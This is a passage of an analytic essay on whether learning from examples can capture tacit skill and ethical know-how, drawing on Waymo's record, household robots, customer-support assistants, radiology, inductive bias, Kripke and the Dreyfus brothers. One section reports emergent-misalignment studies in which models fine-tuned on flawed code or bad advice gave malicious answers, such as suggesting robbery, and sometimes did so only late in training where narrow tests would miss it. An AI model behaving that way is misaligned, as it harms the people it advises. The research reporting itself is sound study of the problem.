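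Waymo's safety figures suggest that learning from examples has captured driving skill, at least on city streets. The company reported in September 2026 that its cars had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. They had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the injury crash rates behind the 82 per cent figure at 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. Over 270 million miles, that is about 180 crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 1,020.

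These are the company's own figures, and the comparison relies partly on estimates. Waymo takes its human benchmark from police records and weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises the number of human injury crashes, because the American road safety regulator estimates that 32 per cent of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a different problem with Sataua. The software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the recorded miles may describe a system that no longer exists.

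The benchmark also excludes freeways, and analysts caution that the figures come from urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Autor's remark that the car drove on maps is therefore still partly true. Waymo (2020) likened its maps to the memory of a driver who has used the same road hundreds of times and can concentrate on whatever is moving. The company still makes such maps before it opens a service. *Waymo to enter EU market with Munich robotaxi plans* (Vimal, 2026) reports that people were to drive the cars around Munich by hand before the planned launch. The comparison with memory is fair, but a competent human driver can also cope with a town they have never visited.

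People help from a distance as well. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of remote assistants on duty at any time at about 70 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, which is far too few to be driving them all. The assistants respond when a car requests information, and the car can reject their advice. Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose how often their cars make these requests, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The frequency matters because a car presumably requests help when its training has not prepared it for a situation, so even infrequent requests could cover a large share of the situations that call for judgement.

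### Closed lanes, police officers and school buses

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor wrote that the Google car would hand over to its human operator if, for example, it met an unexpected detour or a police officer directing traffic where the map showed a signal. Twelve years later, on 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two safety recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over officers directing traffic at junctions, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

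Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents in closed lanes, and brought them back gradually from late July. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven more incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company then stopped freeway rides nationwide. In 2020 Waymo had said that its cars could recognise a closure missing from the map and adjust to it.

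In one of the incidents that led to the ban, a Waymo tried to get past police cars during a traffic break, in which they weave slowly across all the lanes to hold vehicles back from a hazard ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls meeting a traffic break for the first time after moving to California. He didn't know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind because a police officer swerving with lights flashing probably didn't want to be passed. He needed no earlier example of a traffic break because he could guess what the officer wanted.

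The recall over junctions came after a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. A person knows that an order to stop still holds when the officer is out of sight. As with the traffic break, this seems to be the social understanding that Collins thought machines would lack, though the software may simply have failed to keep track of a hidden person. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November, so engineers could evidently fix the fault, whatever its cause.

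Another of the cars' failures doesn't fit his account well. Federal investigators are examining many cases in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, most of them after a software update meant to prevent this. The rule about stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights is one of the most explicit in traffic law. In one case, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes, the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A learned system can fail at a rule that anybody can state, so its mistakes are poor evidence of which parts of driving are tacit.

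Waymo's record so far fits the suspicion Autor reported in 2014 that learned systems would be right on average but miss important exceptions. It also shows that a system can perform well on average and still fail seriously enough for a regulator to intervene, particularly when the average comes from roads other than those where it failed.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A car mostly has to avoid touching things, whereas a household robot has to pick them up. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence published a paper testing a model called π0.5 on this kind of work. The researchers trained it to control a wheeled robot with two arms, partly on about 400 hours of recordings of people guiding such robots through household chores. They also used recordings from other kinds of robot, pictures with captions from the web, and spoken instructions from people coaching the robot through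 a task.

The researchers then tested the robot in homes that were not in the training data, on jobs such as moving dishes to the sink, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. It could often do them using camera images, with no map of the house. The researchers also varied the number of homes in the training data and found that, with about 100, the model did nearly as well in an unfamiliar home as one trained on recordings from that home.

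This is better evidence for Autor's reply than the warehouse robots he described, because nobody rearranged the homes to suit the machine. The comparison between training sets suggests that the robot had learned something about kitchens in general, since memorising 100 kitchens would have been little use in another one. It was still clumsy by human standards. It failed with unfamiliar drawer handles, its own arm sometimes hid the spill it was meant to wipe, and it could stray from its task and open and close the same drawer several times. The tasks also required little precision, as a dish can end up in the sink in many acceptable positions.

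### The habits of good customer-support agents

The best-known evidence from office work comes from *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, first released in 2023. They studied 5,179 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large software company. The company gave its agents an AI assistant at different times, so the economists could compare agents who already had it with those who did not yet have it. The assistant used a language model further trained on the company's chats, with information about which chats had gone well and which agents were top performers. It suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore.

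Agents with the assistant resolved 14 per cent more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34 per cent, while the most skilled and experienced hardly improved. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggested that the assistant had picked up the habits of the best agents and passed them on to the others. Good agents know things like which question to ask first and how to calm an angry customer, but few could write down all of what they do. The best agents gained least, which fits this explanation because they had least to learn from a tool trained on people like themselves. The same pattern could also arise if the tool just saved slow typists some typing and pointed newcomers to the right page of the manual. That is less likely to be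 the whole explanation, because the weaker agents' messages came to resemble those of the stronger ones, and agents who had used the assistant kept some of their improvement when it broke down.

The economists called their evidence suggestive, which seems right. They measured people working with a tool, and a person read each of its suggestions before a customer saw it. The study therefore supports the claim that a model can extract useful parts of a tacit skill from recorded performances, but it gives much less support to the claim that the model has the whole skill and could do the job alone.

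Another study by Brynjolfsson, with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, seems to point the other way. Using American payroll records from late 2022 onwards, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to employment in less exposed ones, even after allowing for changes affecting whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The economists suggested that AI may replace *codified* knowledge, the book learning young people bring from college, more readily than the tacit knowledge people pick up on the job.

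We can't test this hypothesis with the payroll records, because they contain ages and occupations but no measure of what workers knew. Firms that need fewer people often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which would also affect young workers most. The hypothesis is still plausible, though, and it counts against the view that the customer-support study shows AI acquires tacit knowledge as easily as any other kind.

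The two may be compatible, given what "tacit" means in each. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen meant the tricks that workers accumulate with experience. Collins would class many of these as relational knowledge, which people could write down if somebody asked. The customer-support agents had such tricks too, but they did their whole job by typing, and the company kept the text. An experienced site manager or nurse may use tricks that are no harder to state but that nobody has recorded. So how easily AI replaces a worker's knowledge may depend more on whether the work leaves a record than on whether the worker can state the knowledge.

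### Verdicts without the work behind them

A record can also leave out something important. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf observed managers at a major American hospital as they evaluated five machine-learning tools for medical imaging. All five came with high accuracy scores, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them.

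The managers examined the tools' ground truth to find the reason. Qualified experts had supplied the labels, but many of their verdicts were uncertain. In their ordinary work, radiologists may deal with such uncertainty by comparing a scan with earlier ones, reading the patient's history or asking a colleague, but a label records only their conclusion. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf describe this as the difference between experts' *know-what* and their *know-how*, and found that the tools had captured only the know-what.

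High scores could not reveal the problem, because they measured agreement with the same sort of labels. Suppose the experts' labels are right about the disease in 90 per cent of cases, and a tool agrees with the labels in 95 per cent. The tool is right 95 per cent of the time if every disagreement falls on a case the experts got wrong, but only 85 per cent if every disagreement falls on a case they got right. The advertised figure would be 95 per cent either way. To find out which was true, the hospital would need evidence of the disease other than an expert's opinion of the scan, such as a biopsy.

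The study covers one hospital and tools that are now several years old, and the doctors' disappointment doesn't prove they were right. Developers could meet part of the criticism by also giving a model the earlier scans and the patient's history, so that it had much the same evidence as the radiologist. The model would still have to learn how to weigh that evidence from the radiologist's conclusion alone, unless somebody also recorded how the radiologist reached it.

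Radiology poses a bigger problem for Autor's reply than chair recognition does. People recognize chairs at a glance, so their labels capture nearly everything they contribute. Radiologists often do further work to reach a verdict, and a training set of verdicts gives the model no examples of that work.

### Conditions behind the successes

Learning from examples has worked best with many examples, outcomes that somebody can check, experts who agree, and standards that hold still.

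The total number of examples can mislead, because a model needs enough examples that are similar in relevant ways to the case it faces. Waymo adds about 50 million miles every quarter, but presumably most of them contain no police officer weaving across the road. The customer-support study provides some direct evidence of this. In the version published in 2025, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond reported that the assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which agents had little experience of but which still appeared often enough in the training data. Examples are harder to get in robotics, because people write text for their own purposes, but someone usually has to guide a robot's arms just to produce an example.

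Engineers can learn that an example was bad when they can check its outcome. They can tell whether a car hit something, and a customer can report whether the software now works. In radiology, the correct diagnosis may become clear only months later or after an operation, and for some patients it never does. Developers who can't wait use an expert's opinion instead.

Agreement among experts then matters. Nearly everyone agrees about which objects in a street are pedestrians, so it makes little difference who labels them. But if three out of five radiologists see a tumour, a majority vote produces the label "tumour", and training penalises the model for reflecting the other two's doubt. Developers can instead keep all five opinions and train the model to predict how the experts will divide. This preserves the disagreement but doesn't show which experts were right.

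The last condition is that what the examples teach must still hold when the system is used. The meaning of a red light hardly ever changes, but a lane can close overnight, and Waymo's cars had a lot of trouble with closed lanes even though the rule against driving in them had stayed the same. A change in the standard itself would be worse. If the software company decided that its agents should stop offering refunds, an assistant trained on the old chats would keep offering them, and the chats from the agents most skilled under the old policy would be the worst examples to learn from.

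A task need not meet all these conditions. AlphaGo, for example, did not need experts to agree in order to surpass them, because the rules of Go determine who wins. A check on outcomes probably matters most, since it can expose bad labels or a shortage of examples before anyone relies on the model. The hospital's managers had only scores based on the experts' labels, and they learned what was missing by using the tools.

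## What a set of examples leaves undetermined

Even if every label in a training set is correct and records everything relevant about its case, the set doesn't determine what a model should output for a new case, because many rules fit all the examples but give different answers for new ones. Budding's imagined network could have told cats from dogs by their ears or by their pupils. Usually, far more than two rules fit the examples.

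### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a librarian decides whether to waive fines on overdue books, and engineers want a program that makes the same decisions. The engineers describe each case by four yes-or-no features: whether the reader was ill, whether the reader warned the library, whether the reader had been late before, and whether someone else was waiting for the book. Four features allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible cases. The librarian has decided 12 of them, and the other four have never come up. A complete rule must answer yes or no in each of those four, so 2⁴ = 16 different rules fit all 12 of her decisions.

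In any undecided case, eight of these 16 rules waive the fine and eight charge it. The 12 decisions alone therefore give no reason to expect one answer over the other in the thirteenth case, however obvious the answer may look to us.

Ten features allow 1,024 cases. If the engineers label 900 of these, they cover 88 per cent, compared with 75 per cent before. But 124 cases remain unlabelled, so 2¹²⁴ rules (a 38-digit number) fit the labels. A photograph has millions of features, so even an enormous collection covers hardly any of the possible photographs.

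Learners do generalise, so something besides the examples must determine how they do it. This is inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over the others that fit the same examples. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied it in a problem with seven yes-or-no features and 128 cases. They trained networks on 64 cases and tested them on the rest. About 18 billion billion rules fit the 64 labels, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other cases. Ordinary networks favoured simple rules, meaning rules whose answers can all be reproduced from a short description, so they did much better when the correct rule was simple. The researchers then weakened this preference by starting the networks with more widely scattered parameters. These networks also fitted all 64 examples,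 but they made many more mistakes on new cases when the correct rule was simple. Neither kind of network did well when the correct rule was very complex.

A preference for simple rules helps only where the correct rule is simple. "No free lunch" theorems show that all learners do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible rule. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) answer that real problems produce simple data far more often than this average assumes, and that neural networks also favor simplicity. This match probably explains much of why networks work at all, but it doesn't determine which of two fairly simple rules is correct.

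Simplicity also depends on the language used to state the rule, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out. "Waive the fine if the reader was ill" is short in English but would be extremely long as a formula for the pixels of a scanned doctor's note. People often defend a choice of bias by its past successes, according to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026). This defence assumes that new problems will resemble the old ones.

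Two experiments with planetary orbits show how much the choice can matter. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer that predicted the paths of planets accurately. When the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, and a different law for different parts of the data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that what a transformer learns from the same planetary motion can depend on how many past positions it works from. It fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when it had a long record of positions, but learned a model based on forces, like Newton's, when it had only the last two.

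### The pupil who adds two

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a similar problem about people in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines a pupil who has practised continuing the series 0, 2, 4, 6 up to 1,000. When the teacher asks him to go further, he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher objects, and the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000, then add 4". The pupil would also have to work out what any further explanation meant, as Polanyi said of teaching in general. Wittgenstein argued that if following a rule were only a matter of interpreting it, any course of action would agree with the rule under some interpretation. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) treats this as the central statement of the problem.

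The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave it a sharper form in 1982. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply his version to language models. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

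Kripke imagines that you have never added numbers as large as 57. Your past sums then fit addition, but they fit equally well a function he calls "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. His sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125, but asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant addition rather than quus.

The comparison with machine learning holds to the extent that a training set is also a finite history. More examples only move the point at which a quus-like rule could depart from the intended one. Barman and colleagues found that models trained on addition got nearly every sum right up to the length they had trained on, then failed abruptly on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range, but none eliminated the collapse. People also make more mistakes in long sums, though their errors usually increase gradually.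 An engineer can avoid the problem by letting the model use a calculator, but the calculator follows a rule for addition that somebody wrote down.

The comparison fails in two respects. Kripke's sceptic grants us complete knowledge of a person's past behaviour and states of mind, but denies that any of it settles what they meant. Engineers have a more modest problem. A model's parameters fix its output for any input, or at least the probability of each output, so anyone can run the model on 68 + 57 to see its answer. Philosophers call this kind of fact a *disposition*. Kripke objected that a disposition shows only what someone will answer, whereas a rule determines what they ought to answer. Engineers can check a model's addition against the rule because they already have it, but for waiving fines they have only the librarian's judgment to compare with the model's output.

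Kripke's answer to the sceptic was that a way of continuing is correct because a community accepts it and corrects those who depart from it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that a machine may produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, since following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Barman and colleagues add that a speaker is answerable to a continuing practice, while a model is tested against a fixed record of past judgements. Most pupils, though, write 1,002 after 1,000 without needing correction. Barman and colleagues concede that Kripke's answer is limited here, because the practice determines which continuation is correct but doesn't explain what enables anyone to produce it.

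### Dreyfus and Dreyfus on what counts as similar

People seem to share many of their biases. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) found that people solving visual puzzles often made the same wrong guess about the rule, which suggests that the same continuations seemed natural to them. In 1988 Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer at Berkeley, asked whether a neural network could share that sense of what is natural.

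*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, argues that rule-based AI seems to be failing because it assumes that every domain has a theory. The Dreyfuses thought networks might show that people can act intelligently without one. In effect, they had already accepted half of Autor's reply, that stated rules aren't needed, but they had doubts about generalisation.

A network generalises when it gives the same response to new inputs of the same type, and the brothers asked what makes two inputs the same type. If a network makes an unexpected association, its designer will say that it has failed to generalise. One could equally say that it was using a different definition of the type all along. They compared this to intelligence test questions that ask how a sequence continues. Each has more than one possible answer, but most people share a sense of which is reasonable.

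Designers can avoid this difficulty by allowing the network only certain kinds of rule. Suppose the engineers building the librarian's program allow only rules that depend on at most one of the four features. There are ten of these: always waive, never waive, and two for each feature. Any two of them disagree in at least eight of the 16 cases. The librarian has decided all but four cases, so at most one of the ten rules can fit her 12 decisions. The examples now leave no choice between rules, but only because the engineers have excluded every rule that depends on more than one feature. If the librarian waives fines only for readers who were ill *and* warned her, the program can't learn her rule.

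Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that a network built this way displays its designer's intelligence about one context and can't adapt to others. They suggested that a network might need the size, structure and initial connections of a human brain to share our sense of what is appropriate. To learn from its own experience, they thought, it would also have to share our needs, desires and emotions, have a body like ours that can be injured, and take its goals from a culture. Someone who has felt cold, for instance, sees at once what a coat, a blanket and a fire have in common.

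This is a plausible account of where people get their sense of similarity, but it doesn't rule out other ways of getting it. Hubert Dreyfus remained interested in networks, and wrote in a later essay that simulated networks share important structural features with the way skilled people respond directly to situations without representing them in the mind.

### What pretraining can supply

The networks of 1988 started with random connections and learned from a few examples. Today's language models have already learned from a vast amount of human writing before they are fine-tuned. The people who wrote it had bodies, needs and upbringings, and their writing records what they treated as alike. For example, they mention coats, blankets and fires when writing about the cold, and they describe tired people sitting down on crates. A model could therefore acquire much of our sense of similarity without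 ever being cold or tired. This seems the strongest reply to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, because it accepts their account of where that sense comes from and denies only that each learner must have the same experiences.

Tests with abstract puzzles give the reply some support. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 480 puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside" or "above". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. The models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour. OpenAI's o3 got 77.1 per cent right, compared with 73.0 per cent for people.

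The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, where the answer was the colour in the middle, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 chose the second-smallest of the least frequent colour numbers, which happened to be correct. The best models relied on such unintended rules considerably more often than people did.

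The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because people saw pictures without colour numbers, and someone looking at a table of digits might well notice their order too. When the models received pictures, they got far fewer answers right (o3 scored 5.6 per cent without programming tools), but a substantial share of their rules expressed the intended idea. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures don't describe current ones. They do show that a model can outscore people while generalising from the examples in a different way.

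### Narrow examples and broad misconduct

Fine-tuning experiments test the reply more directly, because they show what a pretrained model learns from a narrow set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a quick way to make money. The researchers called this effect, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly across many unrelated ones, *emergent misalignment*.

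Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's group had picked for their interesting results, but 6 per cent on the 48 questions the group had chosen in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the group trained the model on secure code, or on flawed code framed as educational, so fine-tuning on code was probably not enough to cause it. The flawed replies that produced the effect fit both the rule "put security flaws in code" and the rule "harm the person who asks", but flawed code written for a lesson fits the second rule much less well.

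The effect also appears outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers with the help of GPT-4o and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. They asked each copy 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. All of the sets of wrong answers, and none of the correct ones, made the model misbehave broadly. For example, one copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

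Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. One component responded most strongly to pretraining text in which morally dubious characters were speaking. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned copies behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text. A bad character is more likely to give wrong advice about cars, so adjusting the model towards that character lowers the loss, but the model also takes on the character's other behaviour.

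If this is right, the model has learned from pretraining to classify conduct much as people do, by the sort of person who would engage in it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) proposes studying the effect as ordinary generalisation and using the original model's representations to measure similarity. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helps predict how well it will behave on that question afterwards. This finding and the persona experiment both suggest that pretraining largely determines which questions the model treats as similar to the fine-tuning examples.

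This supports the reply to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, but it offers engineers little reassurance. The model had learned a sense of similarity from human writing and still generalized in a way that few people would. A mechanic who learns to give bad advice about brakes to sell more repairs doesn't usually start recommending bank robbery. Knowing that two kinds of conduct are alike in one respect doesn't settle whether that respect is the one that matters here.

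### How models differ on the same examples

Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, whose misconduct rose by 13.4 percentage points on their general test and by 23.1 on a test of deception. They then fine-tuned 12 openly available models twice each on flawed code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two showed the effect both times, and these were among the largest. The other models had learned from much the same kind of human text and were given identical examples, so the different results must come from differences between the models or from chance in training.

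They also found that the effect usually came late. In one run, the large model DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired about 93 per cent of the coding habit after eight training steps but showed no measurable change elsewhere. By the end of training, at step 40, it was misbehaving on unrelated questions. Someone who tested only for flawed code would have seen little difference between the two versions.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight openly available models after training them on 13 sets of harmful or incorrect examples. They tested for eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception and discrimination, and excluded test questions on the subject of the training examples. Their index divides the increase in a model's rate of misconduct by the largest increase possible. A model that went from misbehaving in 20 per cent of its answers to 60 per cent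 would score (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, while copies trained on matching harmless examples scored near zero.

Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size. Some of the differences they found may have other causes, since they trained each model only once on each set. Ministral also became less capable, which can make a model's answers look worse. The fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen because of its unusual design. They also found that the eight questions Betley's group selected could miss changes entirely. On average, models trained on flawed code scored zero on those questions while becoming more discriminatory.

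The mix of examples also matters. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on health advice showed mild misconduct when a quarter of the examples were wrong, while models trained on code did so only when three-quarters were flawed. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six smaller models trained on equal parts harmful advice and ordinary conversation. Only one became clearly misaligned, in 18 per cent of its answers.

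Superficial features of the examples can also change the outcome. Wang and colleagues reversed most of the misconduct in one model with 120 examples of secure code, leaving 0.1 per cent of its answers misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first got a similar result with 40 examples of sound financial advice, and their model then seemed to resist becoming misaligned again. But the sound answers were much longer than the unsound ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, retraining on bad advice made the model misaligned again. They studied only one model closely, so this doesn't overturn the result for GPT-4o, but it does show that their model had also learned from the length of the answers, which nobody intended.

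### Two hundred exceptions in ten thousand

A model can also go wrong by learning too little from its examples. Suppose engineers collect 10,000 cases in which someone asks whether to pass on what a friend has told them in confidence. The right answer is to keep quiet in 9,800 of them and to speak in the other 200, because the friend is in danger or for some other serious reason. A model that always answers "keep quiet" scores 98 per cent but fails all 200 exceptions, which are the only cases that required judgement, since almost anyone could have answered the rest.

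If 200 of 10,000 test cases are exceptions, a model that recognises half of them and gets 150 ordinary cases wrong makes 250 mistakes and scores 97.5 per cent. A model that recognises none of the exceptions but gets every ordinary case right scores 98 per cent, so an engineer who went by the score would choose it. The sceptics Autor cited in 2014 expected this kind of failure.

Training does push a model to learn the exceptions. If a model gives "keep quiet" a probability of 0.98 in every case, its loss is about 0.02 on each ordinary case and 3.9 on each exception. The exceptions are 2 per cent of the cases but account for about 80 per cent of the total loss, and a model that could distinguish them from ordinary cases would remove nearly all of that total. But the loss doesn't determine *how* the model distinguishes them. People may write more when describing a friend in danger than when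 describing an ordinary secret, so a model could lower its loss by relying on length, as Rao and colleagues' model may have done.

Labelling errors make this harder. If 200 ordinary cases are wrongly labelled "speak", half the cases with that label are errors. A learner that favours simple rules may then treat real exceptions as noise. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, the rule ordinary networks reached most often was usually simpler than the correct one.

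Pretraining probably helps here, since human writing contains many stories about secrets that someone should have told. A model trained on them may correctly classify an exception that the 200 examples don't cover, though it is still unclear whether moral verdicts in general share a pattern a model can learn. An ordinary test would reveal little about how well the model handles exceptions. A random sample of 500 cases contains about ten, and a model that gets five of the ten right might have a true success rate on exceptions anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. Engineers can get a better estimate by collecting exceptions on purpose and scoring them separately, but they need someone who can recognise an exception, and the test will still omit the kinds that nobody thought of.

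## Whether ethical know-how is the same kind of skill as driving or recognising a face

Learned models now drive cars through cities and sort photographs very accurately. These successes are only weak evidence that a model could learn ethical know-how, the ability to see what a situation morally requires and to act on it, unless ethical know-how is the same kind of skill. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether it is, and some who call it a skill use the word in a sense that would exclude recognising a face.

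Suppose a clinician learns that a seventy-year-old man has pancreatic cancer that has spread. The day before his appointment, his daughter calls and asks the clinician not to tell him. She says that his wife died of cancer and that he would give up if he knew. At his last visit the man said he would "leave all that to the doctors", which might mean that he doesn't want to hear the results, or only that he trusts the clinician to treat him. The clinician has to decide whether to tell him and, if she does, which words to use, how much to say about the time he has left, whether his daughter should be in the room, and when to stop talking and wait.

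### Five stages from novice to expert

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought that people learn to act well in much the same way as they learn to drive. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1991), in *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise*, warned philosophers against studying the moments when people deliberate and then assuming that similar deliberation lies behind all ordinary decent behaviour. They began instead with driving and chess, which are morally neutral, and described five stages of learning:

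1. A *novice* follows rules about things anyone can check, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
2. An *advanced beginner* also responds to things that only experience makes recognisable, such as the sound of a straining engine.
3. A *competent* driver notices more than they can deal with at once, so they choose a plan that tells them what to attend to, and they feel responsible for how it turns out.
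4. A *proficient* driver sees straight away that the car is going too fast for a wet bend, but still has to decide what to do about it.
5. An *expert* eases off the accelerator without deciding to.

The Dreyfus brothers applied this sequence to conduct. A child learns never to lie and later learns that some situations call for an exception. An ethical expert tells the truth or withholds it as each situation requires, without consulting a rule. On this account, principles are mainly for beginners. Wright, in *Is Ethics a Skill?*, describes the Dreyfuses as trying to undermine the view that moral maturity means conforming to principles. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had ranked people's moral development partly by how far they reasoned from universal principles. *Towards a Phenomenology of Ethical Expertise* concludes, more cautiously, that claiming principled conduct comes later in development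 does not prove it superior to an involved response.

The model fits much of what experienced clinicians do. A junior doctor may start from a checklist for giving bad news: find a quiet room, sit down, ask what the patient already knows, avoid technical terms. An experienced clinician does these things without the list, and she also stops explaining when she notices that the patient is no longer taking anything in. If a student asked how she knew, she might say only that the patient had gone quiet, although patients go quiet for many reasons.

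The daughter's telephone call is different, because most good clinicians would stop and think about it. Stuart Dreyfus and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse later restated the model. They still hold that experts "do what normally works" when things are going normally, but they also describe a kind of deliberation that is particular to experts and differs from a beginner's calculation. This makes the claim about ethics easier to accept, because the claim is then only that good people act well without reflecting *most* of the time.

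Identifying the ethical experts is a harder problem. Chess players win or lose, and bad drivers have more crashes. But a clinician who has spent thirty years soothing patients and telling only their families the truth may respond as fluently as one who tells the patients themselves. Selinger and Crease (2002), in *Dreyfus on expertise*, object that Dreyfus's account would never lead anyone to suspect that experts could endanger a society. O'Connor, in *The Phenomenology of Everyday Expertise and the Emancipatory Interest*, adds that if experts act without reasons, nobody can ask whether they are acting for the wrong reasons. People may still acquire ethical know-how in the stages that the Dreyfus brothers describe, but those stages also fit someone who is becoming fluent in a bad practice.

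The model seems to support Autor's reply. If good conduct is mostly a direct response to situations, the expert may have no rule in mind for engineers to recover, and a network that goes straight from a situation to a response would resemble the expert in that respect. The brothers did not draw this conclusion. They had argued in 1988 that a network would have to share human needs and a human culture before it would treat situations as alike when people do.

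### Acting from a moral teaching

Polanyi gave moral teachings a more lasting role than the Dreyfuses gave rules. *Practical Reasoning as Personal Knowing*, an essay on what his work implies for ethics, includes moral teachings among the things he thought people come to "dwell in", along with their bodies, tools, language and culture. To dwell in a teaching is to rely on it while attending to something else, as someone feeling their way in the dark relies on a stick. When the daughter calls, a clinician who has made honesty her own in this way hears a request to deceive her patient, without reciting a rule against lying. Another clinician might hear only a worried relative.

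In *From Science to Morality*, Lowney suspects that describing experts as dwelling in rules makes the rules sound too solid, since an expert may discard them altogether. This may matter less than it seems for the clinician, because honesty affects what she notices before she begins to deliberate, whether it guides her as a teaching or as a habit of attention.

Polanyi described medical students who learn from cases under a teacher's guidance. Like a trained model, they depend on somebody having the right answers. Teachers can usually get those answers for a symptom, but it is less obvious who has them for the daughter's request.

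Polanyi never worked out a detailed account of moral knowledge, but one of his remarks suggests a difference from other skills. He thought that scientific and artistic standards apply to particular activities, whereas "moral rules control our whole selves rather than the exercise of our faculties". The clinician can stop being a chess player when she leaves the chess club, but to count as an honest person she has to remain honest after she leaves the hospital.

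*Practical Reasoning as Personal Knowing* quotes the theologian Stanley Hauerwas, who makes the related point, about teaching ethics through difficult cases, that much of what people know morally never comes up for decision. The clinician does not consider asking the daughter for money in return for keeping quiet. A record of clinicians' decisions will therefore contain no example of one considering and rejecting that option, and a program that learned only from the record would have no evidence about some of the most basic things clinicians know. Other human writing would supply some of that evidence, since people write about corrupt doctors.

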